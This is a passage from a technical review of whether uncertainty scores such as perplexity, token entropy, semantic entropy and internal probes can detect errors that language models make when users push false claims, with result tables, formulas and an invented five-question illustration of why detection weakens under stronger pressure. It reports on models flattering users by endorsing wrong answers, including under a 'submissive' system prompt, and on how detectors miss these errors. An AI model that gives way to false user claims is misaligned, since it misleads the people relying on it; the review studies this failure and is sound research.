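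The most relevant questions are those that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with a misleading one. On these questions, the spread of the uncertainty scores narrowed in all three models, and in Qwen and Gemma the scores also clearly fell, although we might expect a passage that conflicts with what a model has learned to make it less certain. In a fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, the scores stayed relatively stable. The paper shows these changes as curves but doesn't give their size.

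Uncertainty scores also fell when a correct passage turned a mostly wrong answer into a mostly right one, so the drop seems to come from having a relevant text to answer from, whether or not the text is true. When given a passage, the models were also instructed to answer only from the sources provided, which probably lowered uncertainty further. A model that confidently reports what a false source contains is following that instruction. The false passages induce errors, but nobody in the prompt holds the false view, so the result may not carry over to a user who merely states an opinion.

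The uncertainty score is also unlike the ones covered so far. Zhou and colleagues calculate it from the $K$ largest logits at each step, $a_1$ to $a_K$, and treat large logits as strong evidence:

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

They call this epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, but the formula uses only the sum of the logits. With $K = 2$, logits of 20 and 20 give the same score as logits of 30 and 10 (about 0.048), although the first pair is an even split and the second makes one token almost certain. The team also averages the lowest scores in each reply, which come from the tokens with the most confident predictions. The results therefore don't establish that token entropy or perplexity would fall too, although PARROT's probabilities suggest they would for models that give in easily.

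### Models yield more often when they were unsure

A user's suggestion could also work mainly by changing answers the model already doubted. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* by measuring each model's uncertainty before any pushback. They used about 3,200 multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business, and sampled 100 answers per question from six open models. For GPT-5.4, they sampled 50 answers to each of 300 questions per subject area. The uncertainty $H$ is the entropy of the distribution of sampled answers, so it is 0 when the model picks the same answer every time. In a separate conversation, the model chose from four options. The researchers then offered a fifth, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between it and its original answer. The table shows how often the seven models switched, on average.

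| Questions | Same answer in every sample ($H = 0$) | Answers varied ($H > 0$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

In 27 of the 28 combinations of model and subject area, the models switched answers more often on questions where their answers had varied, though in a few the difference was negligible. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, where it switched on 7.0% of the questions it had answered consistently and 77.2% of the rest. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%.

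Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern, although they split the questions by whether the model's unpressured answer was right. Their results cover six models, with and without reasoning, and with either the user or the professor making the suggestion. In 23 of the 24 resulting comparisons, the model adopted the suggestion more often when its original answer was wrong. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without reasoning adopted the user's suggestion on 8% of the questions it had got right and 25% of those it had got wrong. The exception was GPT-3.5 with reasoning, which adopted the professor's suggestion on 44% of the questions it had got right and 36% of those it had got wrong.

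Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that models are more easily swayed when they lack confidence. That is plausible, but a model can also be confident in a wrong answer. About a quarter of the questions in their study come from TruthfulQA, where a model may confidently repeat a common misconception. Guo and colleagues' split is a more direct test because it measures uncertainty without using the correct answer.

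A model's accuracy is also a poor predictor of how often it will follow a false claim. In PARROT, GPT-4 followed the false claim on 94% of international law questions, although it had answered about 85% of them correctly without the claim. On elementary mathematics questions, it followed the claim only 43% of the time.

### Many abandoned answers were confident ones

Even if a model switches at a higher rate when its answers are unsure, most of its switches can come from consistent answers, because these can be far more common. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 9.9% of all economics questions. Combined with the two rates above, this implies that its answers had varied on only about 4% of the questions. Roughly two-thirds of its switches therefore came from questions it had answered the same way 100 times. For GPT-5.4, the share was about 70% on economics but only about 40% on business, where its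 answers varied more often.

Guo and colleagues describe the switches at $H = 0$ as "pure sycophancy" and attribute them to training. This interpretation is open to question for two reasons. First, zero entropy in a sample isn't complete certainty, since a model that departs from its usual answer 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of giving that answer 100 times in a row. Second, the prompt in the main test was only a request to consider the new option, not a claim that it was right, so some of the switching may reflect a tendency to treat any new option as a hint.

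In further tests that varied that wording, models generally switched more often when the user expressed a belief in the new option or attributed it to a senior economist or an attending physician. In Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B, these wordings raised the switching rate even for consistent answers, while in GPT-5.4 they mainly made switching rise more steeply with uncertainty. Models also switched more often when the new option was the wrong answer they had chosen most often in the original samples, which supports the idea that a tempting answer explains part of the 34% fall in Avena and colleagues' test.

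Models also make confident errors when no one pushes them toward a wrong answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied trivia questions that a model consistently answers correctly when asked directly, then looked for errors when it put the same questions in other prompts with the same meaning. In Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 9% to 43% of the hallucinations on these questions came with high certainty. To check that the models knew the answers, the researchers adjusted the models' internal activations to favor truthful replies. This reduced errors on the known questions by up to 22%, but on unknown questions by less than 8%.

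The team describes its prompts as straightforward and non-manipulative, so these errors aren't evidence of sycophancy. But they weaken the assumption that a model is uncertain when it gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. They also show why a sycophancy test needs a second neutral prompt, worded differently, as a control. Some errors under a pressured prompt might have appeared with any change of wording, and the control would show how many.

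For detection, the way researchers select questions therefore matters a great deal. A strict version of Vennemeyer and colleagues' rule, which keeps only what the model can answer under a neutral prompt, also removes the questions where the model was unsure, and these are the ones where it gives way most readily. The errors that remain are more likely to replace an answer that the model held with confidence. (A later section takes up why the model can then be just as confident in the new answer.)

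### Does training for agreement damage calibration?

One common explanation of sycophancy is that training on human preferences rewards agreement. If so, this training might also make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answer is right. The studies above mostly can't test this because they examine models that have already been trained. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to compare models before and after instruction training to measure how much of the switching comes from instruction training.

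Çelebi and colleagues compared the base and assistant-trained versions of Qwen3.5 at two sizes. The trained versions followed false claims less often than the base versions, by 13 percentage points for the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 27 for the 2-billion one. Their accuracy under pressure was also higher, by 9 and 24 points. So the usual training for assistants doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic. But this training has several stages, and one could encourage agreement while another improves the model's knowledge enough to outweigh that. Çelebi and colleagues also measured only the models' answers, not their confidence.

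A more direct test is to train a model to agree with users and then measure its calibration. An April 2026 experiment did this and found only a small change, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The result provides little evidence that such training harms calibration, but it can't rule that out.

Calibrating a model on neutral prompts doesn't ensure that its confidence is reliable after a user makes a false claim. By default, PARROT uses temperature scaling on neutral prompts to align average confidence with accuracy. Even with this adjustment, GPT-4 was about 95% confident in its wrong answers when the user made a false claim, and only 18% of its answers were right.

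## How well do uncertainty scores find errors that the user has induced?

In the few direct tests, uncertainty scores detect user-induced errors barely better than chance, and sometimes worse. A detector built on perplexity had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.60, compared with the median of 0.652 that Villani and colleagues found for perplexity when users applied no pressure. A score that compares several sampled answers had AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.65.

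An ideal test would ask the same questions at several induction strengths and use AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR to evaluate maximum token probability, perplexity and token entropy at each strength. A limited search found no study that does this. The existing tests use different scores and definitions of an error, and some of the scores need information that a detector wouldn't have in real use.

### Perplexity after a wrong suggestion

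*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing perplexity. It uses Sycophancy-Eval, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues. The Answer part asks a factual question both neutrally and in versions where the user doubts the right answer or suggests a wrong one. A reply is labelled sycophantic, the positive class, if the model switches from a correct answer to the user's incorrect one. In the Feedback part, the model comments on an argument, a poem or a maths solution, and the label depends on whether its assessment becomes more flattering when the user claims to have written or liked the work. Only the Answer part clearly concerns sycophantic hallucinations.

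The team tested two models without instruction tuning, Gemma2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and one with it, Gemma2-9B-IT. Sycophantic replies made up 20–28% of the Answer part and 59–64% of the Feedback part. The table shows AUROC.

| Model and part | Perplexity features | Self-consistency | Attention to the user's claim | NeuroCogMap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B, Answer | 0.571 | 0.651 | 0.647 | 0.685 |
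| Gemma2-9B-IT, Answer | 0.595 | 0.479 | 0.560 | 0.617 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Answer | 0.567 | 0.519 | 0.675 | 0.642 |
| Gemma2-2B, Feedback | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.582 | 0.646 |
| Gemma2-9B-IT, Feedback | 0.523 | 0.560 | 0.649 | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Feedback | 0.539 | 0.402 | 0.657 | 0.660 |

The first column doesn't show plain perplexity. In the Answer part, it shows a small classifier, trained on labelled replies, that combines four numbers. If $y^+$ is the right answer, $y^-$ the user's wrong answer, $y$ the model's reply and $\bar{P}$ the average perplexity of $y^+$ and $y^-$, all under the pressured prompt $x$, the four numbers are

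$$|\text{PPL}(y^+ \mid x) - \text{PPL}(y^- \mid x)|, \quad \text{PPL}(y \mid x), \quad \bar{P}, \quad \text{PPL}(y \mid x) - \bar{P}$$

So the detector needs the right answer as an input. Swapping $y^+$ and $y^-$ leaves all four numbers unchanged, so the numbers don't show which answer is right. Including the right answer does provide a measure of how far apart the two candidates are. The second number is ordinary perplexity, which would probably do no better alone than combined with the others.

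In the same study, ordinary perplexity without a user's suggestion had an AUROC of 0.638 on NQ-Open and 0.624 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.567 in the Answer part. This suggests that pressure makes errors harder to detect, but the questions and the detector also changed, so the difference may have other causes.

The way errors are labeled may also explain some of the gap. An error that the model would have made anyway isn't sycophantic by this definition. If such errors stay in the test, they count as negatives, and a score that correctly flags them as suspicious gets a lower AUROC. The study therefore tests perplexity only on how well it finds errors that the user caused.

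The last two columns show detectors that use the model's internal activity. The attention detector measures how strongly the reply's tokens attend to the part of the prompt that states the user's view. NeuroCogMap groups internal features by the tasks that activate them (270 groups in Gemma2-2B) and trains a classifier on the activity of those groups and the connections between them. It beat the perplexity features in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.17, but the simpler attention detector beat it on Llama-3.1-8B's factual answers. Both detectors learned from labelled examples of the same kind of pressure they were tested on, so these figures don't show how well they would handle a new kind.

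### Does a lean towards the user predict agreement?

*The Hypocrisy Gap* (Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda, 2026) took factual questions from the same benchmark but asked the model to judge the user's answer. The prompt warns that the user might be wrong, then gives the user's wrong answer, introduced by "I think". The model must reason in a few sentences and end with one of two fixed phrases declaring the user correct or incorrect. Because the user is always wrong, every reply that declares the user correct is sycophantic, and these replies form the positive class.

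The baseline is the log-odds of the two verdicts:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{user correct} \mid x) - \log p(\text{user incorrect} \mid x)$$

The baseline measures how strongly the model favors agreeing with the user, not how confident it is. It flags high values as likely errors, whereas an uncertainty score would flag values near zero, where the model favors neither side. The baseline therefore doesn't test whether low confidence reveals sycophantic errors.

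| Model | Log-odds baseline (90% interval) | Hypocrisy Gap (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.421 (0.374–0.474) | 0.731 (0.685–0.776) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.453 (0.387–0.515) | 0.549 (0.486–0.614) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.499 (0.433–0.564) | 0.587 (0.520–0.647) |

The baseline's AUROC never exceeds 0.5, although we would expect a model that leans towards agreement to agree more often. This is probably because the researchers computed the probability of each verdict directly after the prompt, where the instructions call for reasoning rather than a verdict. Feng and colleagues found that a model's preference can reverse while it reasons, so log-odds measured before the reasoning starts may not reflect the model's final preference.

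Random sampling also limits how well any score could do here. The team drew one reply per question at temperature 0.7, and another draw might have ended with the opposite verdict. If the chance of agreement were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, a score equal to that chance would have an AUROC of only 0.83.

The Hypocrisy Gap itself compares the model's internal state under two prompts. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then show the model a question with a claim about its answer and ask whether the claim is correct, without any user. A classifier trained on these neutral prompts finds a direction in feature space that separates true claims from false ones. $T$ is the position along that direction when the neutral prompt contains the right answer,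 and $F$ is the average position of the tokens in the reply under pressure. After standardising both across the test set, the score is

$$H = T - F$$

A high $H$ means that the model's state looks "true" when the model reads the right answer and less "true" when it replies to the user. Shiromani and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is arguing for a claim that its own activations represent as false.

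This comparison favors $H$ in two ways. First, computing $T$ requires the right answer, as with the perplexity features above. Second, the average used to compute $F$ covers the entire reply, including the closing verdict that the score is supposed to predict, while the baseline uses only the prompt. Even so, $H$ clearly worked only for Gemma, since the interval for Qwen includes 0.5.

The team repeated the analysis on questions where the classifier judged that the model recognised the true claim. Like Vennemeyer and colleagues' filter, this is meant to exclude questions where the model didn't know the answer, but it relies on the model's activations instead of its answers. The results hardly changed. AUROCs were 0.41 to 0.49 for the baseline and 0.55 to 0.74 for $H$. For Qwen, the interval for $H$ is the same to three decimals with and without the filter, so the filter probably removed almost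 no questions.

The samples are also small, with 51 to 400 usable replies per model setup. The researchers discarded every reply that lacked one of the two verdicts, and they limited replies to 96 tokens. If that limit cut off longer reasoning before it reached a verdict, the remaining replies would overrepresent quick judgments.

### An earlier test in which uncertainty worked

Uncertainty looked much more promising in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, where Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied questions that assume a false fact, such as that Einstein won his Nobel Prize in 1920 (it was the 1921 prize). They collected facts that Llama-2-chat could recall when asked directly, changed one detail in each and built questions around the false version. From 1,001 facts about films, they made 4,004 questions for each of two model sizes. The 13-billion-parameter model had answered all the direct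 questions correctly, as the selection required, but only 24.3% of the false-premise questions.

One study tested three scores for predicting which answers would be wrong. The first was log-perplexity, and the second averaged log-perplexity over several sampled answers. The third, a "semantic" score, had an AUROC above 0.9 for the 13-billion-parameter model, and the study describes it as far more effective than the other two. The study concludes that models are more uncertain when they hallucinate.

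The semantic score, however, uses the labels. It puts all the correct samples into one group and treats each wrong sample as a group of its own. If $\ell_k$ is the average log-probability of sampled answer $k$ and $K_W$ is the number of wrong samples, the score is

$$U = -\frac{1}{K_W + 1}\left[\sum_{k \text{ wrong}} \ell_k + \log \sum_{k \text{ right}} \exp(\ell_k)\right]$$

(The paper writes the formula with negative log-probabilities, but it only rises with uncertainty if the signs are as above.)

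Suppose the model gives five differently worded answers, each with $\exp(\ell_k) = 0.2$. If all five are right, $U$ is 0. If three are right, it is 1.24, and if only one is right, it is 1.61. The model's probabilities are identical in all three cases, so the score changes only with the number of answers marked correct. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the score could predict hallucinations without an external knowledge base, but computing it requires knowing which samples are correct. The AUROC above 0.9 is therefore poor evidence that the model's own uncertainty reveals these errors.

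Uncertainty scores may work better when a model invents a detail to fit a false premise than when it repeats a wrong answer the user suggested, though none of these studies compares the two directly. One of the question templates asks for the specific reason a person won a prize they never won. The prompt contains no reason, so the model has to make one up. Many reasons would fit, which could spread the model's probability over several tokens. But if a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the wrong answer is already in the prompt and the model only has to repeat it.

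Yuan and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside the model. They replaced the false detail with a meaningless placeholder and measured how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, contributed to the difference. A few heads in the earlier layers had a much larger effect than the rest. Constraining about 1% of the heads raised accuracy by nearly 20%, which fits the idea that the model still had the right fact but the wording of the question interfered with recalling it.

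### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between several answers to the same prompt. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) credits the idea to Kuhn and colleagues (2023). The system first samples a number of answers at random. It then groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one. Each group $C_i$ gets a probability, in the simplest version its share of the samples. The score is the entropy over the groups:

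$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{i} P(C_i \mid x)\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

If seven of ten sampled answers name Canberra and three name Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. If all ten name Canberra, it is 0, even if they word it differently. Semantic entropy therefore leaves out the harmless uncertainty about wording that raises token entropy, but computing it requires generating many answers and comparing their meanings.

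When the user applies no pressure, semantic entropy can detect errors much better than the answer's negative log-likelihood. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.884 and 0.664 respectively for Llama 3.2 3B's answers to TriviaQA. But semantic entropy relies on wrong answers varying from sample to sample. If a user's claim leads the model to give the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten were right.

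A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample. Models can make these errors without any pressure from the user. According to *Yes-Man*, an anonymous paper under peer review, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Too Consistent to Detect* that larger models often make them, even on simple factual questions. Methods that look for disagreement between samples can't distinguish such an error from a correct answer that the model repeats just as consistently.

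Sun and colleagues tested a self-consistency score under pressure. The score is the share of sampled replies in the largest group of similar meaning, and a low share counts as suspicious. It is closely related to semantic entropy. For factual answers, it had the higher AUROC of the two output-based methods with Gemma2-2B (0.651), but it was near chance with Llama-3.1-8B (0.519) and slightly below chance with Gemma2-9B-IT (0.479).

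In the Feedback part of the benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC of 0.402 means that its flattering replies tended to be more consistent than its independent ones. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because that part has thousands of records. It may be because praise for a poem tends to be similar each time, while there are many ways to criticise one.

### Thirty prompts and a submissive assistant

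*Yes-Man* is the only one of these tests that applies semantic entropy itself to false claims that a user wants the model to endorse. It uses 30 prompts. In 12, the user claims authority, for example as a chief surgeon who wants confirmation that the heart has three chambers. Another 11 appeal to the user's feelings, four appeal to the user's identity, and three offer a specious argument.

Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B answered each prompt five times under each of two system prompts (instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's message). One describes a "submissive and agreeable assistant", and the other an objective truth seeker that should correct false premises. Two annotators then labelled each answer as endorsing the false claim, correcting it or doing neither.

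Under the truth-seeking instruction, both models mostly corrected the claim for all 30 prompts. Under the submissive instruction, the 12B model endorsed the claim for about 93% of the prompts and the 27B model for about 70%. Most of the remaining answers offered comfort without taking a position, and none corrected the user.

Semantic entropy was zero for most prompts under both instructions. A detector that flagged any entropy above 0.1 bits caught 0% of the errors with the 12B model and 20% with the 27B model. No other threshold would have caught more without flagging every prompt. With five samples, the smallest possible disagreement is a four-to-one split, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits, so a threshold of 0.1 already flags every prompt whose samples disagree at all.

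The 20% recall is 6 flagged prompts out of all 30, but the paper defines a sycophantic hallucination as an endorsement that the model replaces with a correction under the truth-seeking instruction. The 27B model endorsed only about 21 of the claims, so the recall is between 5% and 29%, depending on how many of the six flagged prompts were among them. The reported precision of 1.00 means little because the calculation treats every prompt as a positive, so no flag could be a false positive.

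The paper doesn't report AUROC, FPR95 or AUPR, but we can calculate them from the entropy it lists for every prompt. In the table below, we count the 30 results under the submissive instruction as wrong, as the paper does, and the 30 under the truth-seeking instruction as right.

| Model | Wrong answers with entropy above 0 | Right answers with entropy above 0 | AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR (chance 0.50) |
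| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

To catch 95% of the wrong answers, the detector has to flag every prompt with zero entropy, which also flags all the right answers. The 27B model's AUROC is slightly above chance, but that result depends on a handful of prompts. *Yes-Man* attributes this small signal to variation in phrasing and enthusiasm, because the answers that differed almost never contradicted each other on the facts.

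The design probably exaggerates how badly semantic entropy does. The submissive instruction adds to the user's pressure. Both conditions contain the same user message, so the difference between the right and wrong answers comes from the operator's instruction. No condition uses an ordinary system prompt or has the user ask the question neutrally, so we can't tell how often the user's words alone would have misled these models.

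Some of the prompts also request agreement outright. One user asks the model to "just agree" that 2 + 2 is 5 because being corrected makes them panic. A model that complies may only be following an instruction, in which case we shouldn't expect its samples to vary. Another prompt asks whether a three-chambered heart is a valid teaching simplification, not how many chambers the heart has.

Two technical choices could have lowered the entropy further. The paper limits answers to 20 tokens, which would have cut off a qualification that came after an initial agreement. It also groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's content. Two sentences that differ only by a "not" can have similar embeddings, so the grouping can merge contradictory answers. Such merging is less of a concern here because the annotators found no corrections under the submissive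 instruction.

*Yes-Man* contrasts semantic entropy with a "neutralized consistency check", which asks the question again under the truth-seeking instruction and flags an endorsement that turns into a correction. The check caught every error. But that is also how the paper defines an error, so it couldn't have missed one. (Asking again in a neutral way may still be useful, and a later section considers it as a general method.)

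The paper's other alternative is to search the answers for phrases such as "that is not true". This detects whether the model contradicts the user, which is enough to identify errors only because every user in the test is wrong.

### What the results can be compared on

We can at least compare each AUROC with the chance level of 0.5.

| Test | Score | Positive class | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
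| Sun and colleagues, Answer part | Classifier on perplexity features | Right answer replaced by the user's wrong one | 0.57–0.60 |
| Sun and colleagues, Answer part | Self-consistency | The same | 0.48–0.65 |
| Shiromani and colleagues | Log-odds of two verdicts | Any agreement with the user's wrong answer | 0.42–0.50 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Semantic score that uses the labels | Wrong answer to a false-premise question | Above 0.9 (13B model) |
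| *Yes-Man* | Semantic entropy | Reply under the submissive instruction | 0.47 and 0.58 (calculated) |

Every score in the table except the one that uses the labels performs close to chance. The tests agree, which is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to one score or one dataset, although the tests by Sun and colleagues and by Shiromani and colleagues draw on the same benchmark.

Smaller differences between the rows don't mean much. The perplexity classifier scored 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B and the log-odds baseline scored 0.50 for the same model family on similar questions, but the tests differed in whether the model had instruction training, whether the detector had labelled examples, and whether it used the reply. None of the sycophancy tests included maximum token probability or token entropy, so these results can't show how those two scores compare with each other or with perplexity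 under user pressure.

The tests can't show how detection changes with induction strength either. *Yes-Man* uses four kinds of pressure, but each comes with its own false claims, so a difference in detection between them could be due to the claims rather than the pressure. None of the studies reports FPR95 for user-induced errors, and the values calculated above for semantic entropy mostly reflect how many answers tied at zero.

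A more basic limitation is that the tests contain few or no cases in which the user suggests the right answer. Suppose 1,000 users each suggest an answer and 800 of them are right. The model agrees with all 800 and with 100 of the 200 who are wrong. A detector that perfectly recognises agreement would flag 900 replies, but only 100 of them would be errors, a precision of 11%. In a test where every user is wrong, the same detector would have a precision of 100%. This matters most for the internal detectors, which may have learned signs of agreement, and for the phrase search in *Yes-Man*, which may have looked for them. Perplexity and semantic entropy could instead miss errors by giving low suspicion scores to agreement whether the user is right or wrong.

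All the models in these tests have open weights and at most 27 billion parameters. In Çelebi and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 gave the user's false answer only about 10% of the time, and its average confidence hardly changed. A detector for a model like that would have to find a few errors among many correct answers, and none of these tests shows whether the model's uncertainty would reveal them.

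## Why does detection weaken when the user pushes harder?

A model's uncertainty is highest when two answers are about equally likely. When the user pushes mildly, a weakly held right answer becomes slightly less likely than the wrong one, so the model gives the wrong answer with high uncertainty and a detector can catch it. When the user pushes hard, many right answers become much less likely than the wrong ones, so the model makes those errors with low uncertainty. The right answers it still gives have high uncertainty, because the push has made the wrong answers almost as likely.

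### A five-question illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show the mechanism, so it isn't data. A model answers five questions, each with only two possible answers, the right one and the one the user suggests. On a neutral prompt, the log-odds $L$ favor the right answer by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A push of size $s$ lowers each of these by the same amount. The model gives whichever answer is then likelier, and its confidence is the probability of that answer:

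$$d = L - s, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|d|}}$$

The answer is right if $d$ is positive and wrong if $d$ is negative, but the confidence depends only on the size of $d$. A right answer with $d = 1.5$ and a wrong answer with $d = -1.5$ both have a confidence of 0.82.

| Log-odds on the neutral prompt | No push | Push of 1.5 | Push of 2.5 | Push of 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
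| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 (wrong) | 0.82 (wrong) | 0.97 (wrong) |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.62 (wrong) | 0.92 (wrong) |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.82 (wrong) |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.62 (wrong) |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

With a push of 1.5, only the first answer is wrong. The model's confidence in it is 0.62, which is lower than its confidence in three of the right answers and equal to its confidence in the fourth, so AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. A threshold that flags the wrong answer also flags the tied one, which is one of the four right answers, so FPR95 is 0.25. Half of the flagged answers are wrong, so AUPR is 0.50 if tied answers enter the ranking together.

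With a push of 2.5, two wrong and three right answers form six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.62 scores lower than two right answers and ties with the third. The wrong answer at 0.82 scores lower than one right answer, ties with another and scores higher than the third. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Catching both errors also flags two of the three right answers. Precision is 0.5 at both errors, so AUPR is still 0.50.

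With a push of 4.5, the only right answer has a confidence of 0.62. It ties with one error and looks more suspicious than the other three, so AUROC is 0.5/4, or 0.125. Any threshold that catches all four errors also flags the right answer. Precision at the four errors, in ranked order, is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which averages 0.68.

| Push | Wrong answers | AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR | Chance level of AUPR |
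| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1 of 5 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 | 2 of 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 4.5 | 4 of 5 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.8 |

AUPR is highest where the detector is worst, because a larger share of the answers there are wrong, which raises AUPR's chance level. As the user pushes harder, AUPR goes from well above that level to below it.

Between the first push (1.5) and the last (4.5), the average confidence of the errors rises from 0.62 to 0.83, while that of the right answers falls from 0.83 to 0.62. Each 0.62 comes from a single answer, since there is only one error at 1.5 and one right answer at 4.5. Perplexity and entropy would give the same results here because there are only two possible one-token answers.

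A push of 6 makes all five answers wrong, with log-odds of −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1. The model then has the same five confidences as it had without a push, in reverse order. Someone who saw only these confidences couldn't tell whether the answers were all correct or all wrong.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

Suppose the operator of the five-question model flags any answer with confidence below 0.7. On the neutral prompts, this correctly flags nothing, because every answer is right.

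| Push | Errors caught | Right answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No errors to catch | 0 of 5 |
| 1.5 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| 2.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 4.5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| 6 | 0 of 5 | No right answers left |

At 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5, the detector flags two of the five answers, one wrong and one right. The number of errors rises from one to four over this range, but the number of flags stays the same, so monitoring how often the detector flags answers wouldn't reveal the problem. At 6, it flags none of them.

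Choosing a new threshold doesn't help at a push of 4.5, because any threshold low enough to avoid flagging the right answer flags no wrong ones either. Flagging the confident answers instead would work on these five questions, but the operator would have to know that the push was strong and that the user was wrong. If a user pushed equally hard for the right answer, the log-odds would rise to between 5.5 and 9.5, and the reversed detector would flag those correct answers first.

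There is some direct evidence that recalibration can't undo this kind of error. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six open-weight models on seven sets of questions. They read the probabilities of the answer options, inserted six lines asserting a wrong option, and read the probabilities again. When the models abandoned a right answer, they were usually confident in the wrong one, and simple recalibration didn't restore the original answer. Temperature scaling couldn't have done so, since it never changes which option is likeliest. (The assertions came from invented peers, experts or no stated source, so these are induced errors but not sycophantic ones.)

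Thresholds can also fail when the ranking is still partly correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a model's internal activations. In the training examples, the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question. The table shows how well the probe worked on other kinds of pressure without retraining, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

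| Type of pressure | Accuracy at the original threshold | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same wording as in training | 99.4% | 1.000 |
| Close paraphrases | 99.5% | 1.000 |
| The user objects after the model has answered | 50.8% | 0.786 |
| The user gives an argument for the wrong answer | 51.8% | 0.752 |

Under the last two kinds of pressure, the probe still ranked sycophantic answers above others more often than not, but its decisions were no better than chance. A new threshold could recover part of its performance. It wouldn't fix confidence in the five-question model, because there the ranking reverses. The probe also had an easier task than a deployed detector, because the researchers tested it on prepared answers fed to the model.

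### What pooling several strengths hides

Suppose a researcher combines the neutral prompts and all three pushes into a single test set of 20 answers, 7 of them wrong. Confidence has an AUROC of 0.875 at one strength and 0.125 at another, but the researcher would see only the combined figure of 0.64 and could mistake confidence for a weak but usable detector.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a study of reasoning attempts, gives a formula that explains the 0.64. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits the pairs of right and wrong answers into those from the same group and those from different groups. If $\lambda$ is the share of pairs from the same group, then

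$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

The groups in that study are combinations of a problem and a model, but they could equally be induction strengths. In the pooled set of 20 answers, only 14 of the 91 pairs compare answers given at the same induction strength, and their AUROC is 0.57. The other 77 pairs compare answers given at different strengths, and their AUROC is 0.65. The pooled AUROC therefore mostly reflects comparisons across strengths, such as a wrong answer given under pressure against a right answer given without it.

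Because stronger pushes cause more errors, a detector could get a high pooled AUROC without examining the answers. Scoring each answer only by how hard the user pushed would give a pooled AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for confidence. At any single strength, every answer would get the same score, so the AUROC would be 0.5. A classifier trained on mixed prompts could learn to score answers this way from the user's tone.

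In real data, a very large share of pairs can come from different groups. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared reasoning attempts at the same question with attempts at different questions, and on average 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. A score called the logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 for attempts at the same question.

Pooling can also make the worse of two detectors look better. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives this as a reason not to use pooled AUROC as its headline result, and relates it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when someone combines them. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) looked for such cases in saved scores from 35 uncertainty methods on 11,019 language-model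 answers. It found pairs of methods where one was better within each task but worse on some mixture of tasks. In one example, shifting about 13% of the mixture was enough to reverse the order by one percentage point of AUROC. (In the data held back for confirmation, it took about 17%.)

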